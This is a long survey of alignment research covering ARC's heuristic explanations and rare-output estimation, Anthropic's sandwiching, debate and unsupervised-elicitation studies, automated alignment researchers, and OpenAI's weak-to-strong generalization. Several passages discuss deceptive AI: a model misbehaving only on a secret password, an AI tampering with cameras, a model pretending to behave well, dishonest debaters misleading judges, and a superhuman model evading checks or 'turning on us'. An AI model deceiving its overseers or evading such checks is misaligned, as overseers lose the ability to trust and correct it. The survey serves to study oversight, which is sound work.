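Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sensible estimator should have. For example, it should respect proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not change its answer. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best one tracks selected correlations between quantities and assumes that the rest are zero, which can give impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but nobody has worked out the correlation between X and Z. If the estimator assumes that it is zero, it puts the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² at −1.2, although a square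 can't be negative. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later proposed another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

An opponent who chooses which arguments to present can also mislead an estimator without saying anything false. Christiano and colleagues found that a debate between two opponents does not reliably fix this. In a simplified version of their example, a third of the terms in a long sum equal 2 and the rest equal −1, so the terms average zero. One debater reveals 2s and the other reveals −1s. Each exchange raises the estimate by 1, even though the true total is probably close to zero. Christiano and colleagues thought that such problems arose only for badly behaved quantities, and wrote that the whole project would be called into question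 if they arose everywhere.

### Proofs, estimates and surprise

A proof would give more certainty than a heuristic explanation, so ARC had to say why it did not try to prove that networks are safe. It supported work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small network to pick the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but requires the longest proof. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure give better bounds for their length.

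In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC welcomed this link between understanding a network and finding short proofs, but argued that proofs would not work for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including ways that make no difference to its behaviour. Suppose one neuron in an image model detects curves and passes the result to another. To prove anything about the second neuron, a researcher must show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, the researcher assumes that there is no such neuron until someone finds one. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the number-picking network, and its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds did. Unlike a proven lower bound, however, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

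ARC also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. It proposed surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of seeing a coin land the way someone called it. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the details the explanation has to take as given. This stops anyone from explaining a behaviour by listing every instance of it, unless no shorter account exists. ARC's example is a circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of its 8 inputs.

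| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a full proof, because either a statement or its negation is always true. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total on its own, but it makes the final step possible. An automated search that kept only large improvements could stop before reaching the proof.

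ARC hoped to run such a search alongside a model's training. It would write a general explanation with adjustable numbers and use gradient descent to reduce the total surprise, much as training reduces the model's errors. However, the circuit has only a few dozen gates, and ARC later described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many details missing.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran a more direct test on real networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they tried to estimate how often a model produces very rare outputs. These estimates matter because a failure too rare to appear in training may still happen once the model has answered billions of questions, or once someone looks for inputs that cause it.

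They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a given token. They measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs per token, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

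Wu and Hilton compared two types of method, with two versions of each. In the first type, importance sampling, the researcher draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target token, then corrects for the changed probabilities. If an input is drawn 1,000 times more often than it normally would be, each success with it counts as a thousandth of one. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

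Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and doesn't require seeing the target token. Just before it outputs a token, the model represents its input as a list of 512 numbers. The main method of this type, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, both would be extreme once in 100 million inputs, too rarely to see directly, but each part would be extreme six or seven times in 65,000 runs. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

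To grade the methods, Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7, so missing a danger costs more than exaggerating it. They also rescaled each method's raw estimates to fit the results as well as possible. The best single guess for all tokens stands in for ordinary sampling.

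| Average loss (lower is better) | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All four methods beat ordinary sampling on average, though the bell-curve method barely did. Importance sampling did best. QLD, which used ARC's presumption of independence, lost much of its advantage as the models got bigger. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, it improved for a while but levelled off at a worse score than the sampling methods. The presumption was therefore at fault, because the two parts it treated as independent were only uncorrelated.

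By the standard of empirical adequacy, this would be a reason to use importance sampling. Wu and Hilton stayed interested in the losing approach because they could describe a case where importance sampling must fail. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 seemingly random bits. If a model computed it, nobody could find an input that led to one particular output, so importance sampling would find no examples to count. But treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password could pose the same difficulty.

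The researchers wanted to lower the probability of a bad output as well as measure it. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the output and training the model on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. A method that estimates the probability without such inputs could offer a new way to train models.

The experiment is still far from that use. Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, unlike in real text. Anyone worried about a single token could block it, but the outputs that worry Wu and Hilton involve long plans. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returned to the same range of probabilities with a new scoring rule. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. Wu and Hilton had noted that earlier methods of this kind still had to find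 examples of the event.

### One plan, and what it rests on

Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024) describes how these projects were meant to fit together. With good explanations of a network, researchers could distinguish different reasons for the same behaviour and estimate the chance of rare failures. Distinguishing reasons would help with eliciting latent knowledge, and both abilities would help keep a model aligned on inputs unlike its training data. A later ARC overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan.

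The plan can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour of a network has an explanation. ARC called this the no-coincidence principle, and Hilton noted that counterexamples to it could be an obstacle. He also listed the risk of choosing arguments in a biased way as an unsolved problem.

A reader with a background in mathematics objected that ARC's whole plan depended on heuristic explanations, and that ARC had shown little evidence that they could do what the plan required. The reader liked the individual ideas, but compared the overall plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from simple rules like those of the Game of Life. Knowing when to treat two parts of a network as independent is useful, but a theory of independence would not necessarily show which account of a network is correct or which behaviour is suspicious. ARC had not even proposed an independence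 assumption that would capture how an image model represents the texture of a cat's fur. The reader thought that successful mathematical theories in physics had grown out of work on particular systems, and wanted ARC to do more work of that kind.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and said his reply did not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending a mathematical approach to explaining networks, but agreed that ARC had focused too much on one version of it. He pointed out that the more descriptive work of other interpretability researchers had rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks. The reader answered that this was too strict a test for a young science, since Darwin's theory counted as progress long before anyone used it to breed better crops. The original complaint still stood after this exchange, because ARC had a clear account of what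 explanations would be good for but much less evidence that anyone could find them.

A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 wrote about that difficulty after leaving. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model's behavior has to assume such facts. But an explanation that also assumes the model behaves well when asked to will never reveal that the model is only pretending. ARC had no rule for deciding which facts an explanation could assume.

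ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line by having the search explain the most important things first, within a limited computation budget. The theorist doubted that anyone could specify what was important. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that plans to deceive people. ARC considered starting from a slow but trustworthy system that recognises catastrophes and tracing its alarms back to the parts of the model that matter, but it had no method for doing the tracing.

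Some explanations also have to refer to goals. People can expect to find food in a shop without tracing each delivery, because the staff are competent and want to keep the shelves full. A similar explanation for the vault would be that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond. But that is true both of an AI that guards the diamond and of one that tampers with the cameras, so the explanation cannot distinguish between them, as ARC needed it to.

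According to the theorist, people at ARC usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, which would make it well worth pursuing. The theorist's own estimate was much lower, though they thought some useful technique might still come out of the work. Hilton replied that the research was best justified by a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. After further discussion, he accepted that even this goal could not avoid the "Barack Obama" problem in any realistic use, because dangerous models will have learned from real data.

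By 2026 ARC had changed its answer and aimed to explain everything that follows from computation alone, taking only simple facts about the training data as given. It no longer thought that the search had to decide what was important. It also adopted the measurable target of matching the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC would try to explain networks that had learned from real data only after it could do this for purely computational ones.

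## Anthropic from sandwiching to unsupervised elicitation, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic's first alignment experiments, in 2021, used simple methods to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless. The company also began its work on scalable oversight with a simple method. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment based on Cotra's sandwiching proposal, in which people were given the simplest help available, an AI assistant to chat with.

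### People with an unreliable assistant

Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge that is in a language model's training data but that most people lack. QuALITY has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful, and it often made mistakes on both tasks.

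Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not train it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
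| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning aloud | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. In comparisons between groups, the assistant closed half the gap to the experts on MMLU and about four-fifths of it on QuALITY, although the expert figure for MMLU is a guess.

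Participants worked out for themselves when to trust the assistant. On MMLU, they learned to accept its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice separately, clearing the conversation in between so one reply could not influence the next. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of these tricks worked. Nobody could give them that feedback in real oversight. It may not have raised their scores much, since they improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but it did spare them from having to decide when a method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY).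 Sandwiching requires supervisors who are weaker than the model, but excluding people who outperform the model makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

The worst problem was overconfidence. When the group's weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes believed a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it. The researchers concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

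### Two debate experiments that found nothing

A person who chats with a single assistant has to find its mistakes alone, whereas in a debate an opponent also looks for them. Bowman worked at both New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, and much of the programme's research on debate came from NYU.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer, with supporting quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not help, and about a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

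The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the 16 best judges from a pilot and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw rebuttals as well. These differences are small enough to be chance. The arguments also made no difference when the payment scheme gave judges a strong reason to abstain unless they were sure.

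### Hiding the story, and why consultancy is the baseline

In the next experiment, judges could not read the story at all. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from NYU's debate team. Two debaters who had read the story each defended a different answer, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software confirmed were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

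Judges reported how confident they were, and the researchers scored them by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores about −0.25, and one who gives it only 10% scores about −3.4. Judges therefore do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

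Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer and the judge can question them. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who tries to convince the judge even when the assigned answer is wrong. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so the judge has no reason to favour it before hearing the case, just as a judge has no reason to favour either side before a debate.

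Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent can supply in a debate. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so the average judge in a consultancy would have done better by guessing immediately.

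Consultancy is a harsh baseline, however, because the consultant is wrong half the time. Ordinary assistants are wrong less often, and a judge who always believed one that was right 90% of the time would beat both figures. The result shows that judges do better with debate than with consultancy when an expert may be lying, but not that they do better with debate than with the assistants people already use.

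Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why debate helped here but not in the earlier studies. Debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, so lying was riskier. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. Judges also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debate. The comparison had also changed. Parrish and colleagues had tested whether adding arguments to quotations helped judges, and found that it didn't. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are better than one, and had no group of judges who saw only quotations. The results could both be correct if much of the benefit of debate comes from having an opponent who picks out the quotations that the other side would leave out.

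### AI debaters

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert, with human judges, and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer, which left little for an opponent to add.

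Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results by making the models more persuasive. Their best debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the version most likely to convince a judge. Each debate had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words, and the software again checked quotations.

| Study | Experts | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
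|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI model | 76% | 54% |

With no expert at all, human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 60% and the AI judge 48%.

As debaters became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the correct answer, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018 when they argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. This difference matters more than any single score because developers can make a model more persuasive without knowing the correct answers. If the pattern holds, making debaters more persuasive would also make the judges' verdicts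 more accurate.

This result may not hold everywhere. When human judges made mistakes in debates, the most common cause was that the honest side had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters could correct that, but dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues warned that their high scores might partly reflect dishonest debaters who had not found the best tricks. Khan and colleagues used models trained with RLHF, which tends to make them honest, so the results may not apply to a model that sets out to deceive. Without the quotation checker, a debater could invent a different story. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, later agreed that QuALITY was a narrow test and that debate needed trials in other domains. It is also unclear whether hiding a story from a judge accurately simulates a model that reasons better than its judge.

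Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a serious problem, though they had troubled OpenAI's debates about physics. This is not surprising, since a few lines of a story can often settle a question about it. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the text on average. For harder questions, the NYU and Anthropic researchers planned to let judges leave a debate undecided. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the agenda, Bowman (2023) said he cared more about being able to trust a method's answers than about getting an answer to every question. A judge who knows when to abstain would make obfuscated arguments less dangerous, but debate would then answer fewer questions.

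### Training models to debate

Choosing the best of 16 arguments doesn't change the model, but Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic had already tried training debaters, as he described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. In earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to respond to each other, so he had two copies of a Claude 2 model each write an opening statement without seeing the other's. A judge model read both statements and scored the two answers. One copy was rewarded by the difference between the scores, and the other was penalized by the same amount. The judge was also trained, using the correct answers.

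On new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second model that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, so some of the judge's success came from questions it could guess without the debate. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, which Radhakrishnan attributed to the models' limited abilities. Training the judge also required correct answers, which nobody has for questions beyond human knowledge. He proposed training a judge on tasks with known answers and then testing it on a new kind of task.

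*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps to show which part of debate makes judges more accurate. It compares debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two consultants do not rebut each other.

| Accuracy | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
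| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant on easy questions, and about five of the nine points on hard ones. Judges were no more accurate after two turns of debate than after one. In the 2018 proposal, rebuttals are supposed to make lying a losing strategy, but so far they had added little.

### Labels without people

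In sandwiching and debate, a person, or a model standing in for one, gives the final verdict. A model trained on those verdicts also learns the judge's mistakes, as ARC's human simulator does. Sandwiching researchers tried to improve the person's judgement, but Jiaxin Wen and others removed the person from the labelling altogether in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).

Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), relies on the fact that a pretrained model has often already learned a concept such as "correct answer to a maths problem" from its reading. The method looks for a set of labels that fit together well in the model's view, then trains the model on them. It scores a set of labels by

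score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α sets how much the first term counts. The first term measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. Suppose it gives each of three labels a probability of 90% after seeing the other two. The sum is then about −0.3. If flipping one label lowers the probabilities to 10%, 70% and 70%, the sum falls to about −3.0, so the original labels are better.

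Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true". The second term guards against this with simple logical rules. For example, two different final answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and two replies can't each be better than the other.

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, since even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ sets. ICM starts with a few randomly labelled examples and adds others one at a time, correcting contradictions as it goes. It keeps a change that raises the score. It sometimes also keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor starting point, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

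In a version for larger datasets, the model first labels every example. The procedure then splits the examples into groups, putting any that could contradict each other in the same group. With 1,000 examples in five groups, a copy of the model trains on 800 labels and relabels the other 200, and this repeats until every group has new labels. After correcting contradictions, the procedure trains the model on the full set and starts another round.

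Wen and the others tested ICM on checking answers to school maths problems, judging whether answers to misleading questions were true, and choosing the more helpful of two replies. Models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as models trained on the datasets' own labels, and better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Language models are much better than people at telling whether a man or a woman wrote a piece of text, and ICM also beat human labels on that task. This result is the best argument for training without human labels, because they would have limited the model's performance.

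ICM cannot teach a model an arbitrary preference. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's training made that the natural way to sort poems. People therefore still have to supply any goal that is peculiar to them. The original search also works badly with long texts, because it has to fit many examples into the model's input at once.

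A more basic difficulty is that coherent labels need not be true. They could reflect what most people believe, and ICM has no outside check that would reveal when a common belief is wrong. In 2021, ARC had a similar worry about its own consistency checks.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why methods such as ICM and debate can work without correct labels. It defines coherence as how probable a model's behaviours are together. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which will fail on new cases. Choosing the most coherent way narrows the options, much as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. The paper argues for using pretrained models to measure coherence because they are the best available approximation to the data they learned from. Good generalisation does not guarantee correctness, however,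 because a model that generalises well from human writing can still repeat human mistakes.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic gave some of the research itself to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to find better ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their methods. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on correct labels.

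Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, AI agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had more working time than two people could have in a week, so the comparison is better evidence of what developers can buy than of the agents' skill.

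A secondary account in Claw Times lists unsupervised elicitation among the four methods the human researchers tried. If that is right, a method that had matched correct labels in 2025 recovered less than a quarter of the gap here. This may be because ICM can only draw out what a model already knows, and the strong model was fairly small, with 4 billion parameters. Another secondary account, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, reports that the agents' own method improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only half a point, too little to rule out chance, so a method that works for one pair of small models may be of little use on other models.

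In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and others in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried the approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that devised training methods and data to reduce each failure while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

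For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat theirs, and starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve the results. But the researchers could not test and revise their methods before submitting them, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done if they could.

In the title, "well-characterized" means that public benchmarks already measure all ten failures, so a computer can score each attempt without a person judging whether the agent's reasoning is sound. The held-out tests make it less likely that the agents merely learned to game the benchmarks, but they can't reveal a failure that no one has thought to measure.

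*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automating the rest of alignment research, much of which has no clear score, could go wrong. An AI might produce convincing research with a serious error that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then be confident that their next system was safe when it wasn't. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had made the same kind of mistake on exam questions, where an answer key exposed it.

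## Weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI, 2023 onward

The last part of OpenAI's 2022 plan was to train AI to do alignment research. In July 2023 the company made this the goal of a new team, Superalignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, gave the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on controlling smarter AI.

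To align this first researcher, the team needed a training signal for work that people can't easily judge. Part of that signal would come from AI systems that help people evaluate the work, as in the critique experiments. The team also wanted to understand how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It would then validate the trained model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internals. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

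Leike and Sutskever said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine-learning and safety researchers. This is a looser test than the worst-case standard, because researchers decide how much evidence is enough.

### A small model in place of the person

Generalisation beyond human supervision is hard to study while people can still judge most of what models do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. Unlike sandwiching, this set-up needs no people, so researchers can run it quickly on any task with known answers.

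Each experiment has three training runs:

1. A small pretrained model trains on correct labels for half of the examples. It then labels the other half, making mistakes as it goes. This is the weak supervisor.
2. A large pretrained model trains on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, to show how well it can do. Its score is the ceiling.

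The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, classified photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student, a classifier built on a newer vision model that had learned from images without labels, reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. Its PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42. A weaker vision model reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. A high PGR means that little of the student's ability was wasted, but the student may still not be very accurate.

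### Language, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. The other two tasks were finding the best move in chess puzzles and predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred. The last task matters most for alignment because reward models do it in RLHF.

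| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls | Bootstrapping |
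| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little improvement | Generative finetuning |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, although they were trained only to match the supervisors' labels. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language questions, though the median with the smallest supervisor was only about a quarter. In chess, very weak supervision made some students worse than the same model with no further training. From the reward modelling results, the researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

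They then tried to discourage students from copying their supervisors' mistakes. In the most successful method, the student trains towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

If the supervisor puts the chance that an answer is correct at 80% and the student puts it at 30%, ordinary training would pull the student towards 80%. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the student's 30% rounds to 0 and the target becomes 0.25 × 80%, or 20%, so the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. The cut-off for rounding moves so that half of the student's answers count as "yes", which suits datasets where half the correct labels are "yes". α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so at first the student mostly learns from the supervisor.

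With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence term raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 then performed almost as well as a GPT-3.5-level model, even though its supervisor was only a GPT-2-level model. The term slightly reduced the performance of smaller students.

Bootstrapping divides a large gap in model size into smaller steps: the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels new examples for a still larger one, and so on. Using two intermediate models clearly improved results in chess, where large gaps had been the problem, but helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

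For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This generative finetuning raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student.

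No method worked on all three tasks, and many failed altogether, including training the student to give the same answer when a question was reworded. Students also tended to pick up their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on language questions, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The researchers checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process to guard against tuning the methods to the tests.

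### Pointing to a concept the model already has

Burns and colleagues hypothesized that a strong pretrained model already represents the concept its supervisor is meant to teach. If a model can write complicated code, it probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which concept to use, and flawed labels might be enough for that.

Some of the results support this. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. In another test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on correct labels to read answers from the student's last internal layer. The classifier was right 72% of the time before any further training of the student, and 78% after the student was trained on weak labels. Training the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak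 labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the student, even where the student itself answered wrongly.

Debate, critiques and amplification are meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, while weak-to-strong training is meant to produce a student that generalises past the supervisor's mistakes. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh described these as compatible approaches to the same problem. Anthropic's later work on unsupervised elicitation relies on the same assumption as Burns and colleagues' work but doesn't use a weak supervisor.

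Leike suggested several ways to combine the two approaches in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. For example, people could compare a model's answers with help from AI critics, and the strongest available model could then learn a reward model from those comparisons using weak-to-strong methods. People could also judge a set of debates, and a strong model could generalise their verdicts to new debates. AI help would provide better labels for tasks it makes possible to evaluate, and generalisation would cover tasks that are as hard to judge as to do.

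Leike was uneasy about relying on generalisation alone. He called it a "leap of faith" to do so on tasks nobody can check, and thought a superhuman model would probably recognise when developers were doing this. He described that moment as "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". He preferred to use weak-to-strong training as one check among many. A model's claims should agree with those of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods, with its own critiques, with its answers to reworded questions and with what researchers find by examining its internals. A model that passed every check would be either honest or an extremely consistent liar, and each new check would mean that a model had to be more capable to lie consistently. ARC had worried in 2021 that a bad reporter could learn to pass such checks, but Leike only needed them to be too hard for the best model of the day.

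Leike also estimated how large a gap the combined methods had to cover. An automated alignment researcher might have up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining computation of a human-level model, or four factors of ten. Ordinary weak-to-strong training might cover one of them. Another one or two might be covered because judging work is easier than producing it. OpenAI's contractors had been able to judge the work of models with 100 to 1,000 times the computation of models that wrote as well as the contractors did. AI help with evaluation would have to cover the rest. Leike called the total a rough guess and pointed out that, because models' strengths are so uneven, a model better than people at every part of alignment research might be further ahead than this.

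### Replications and negative results

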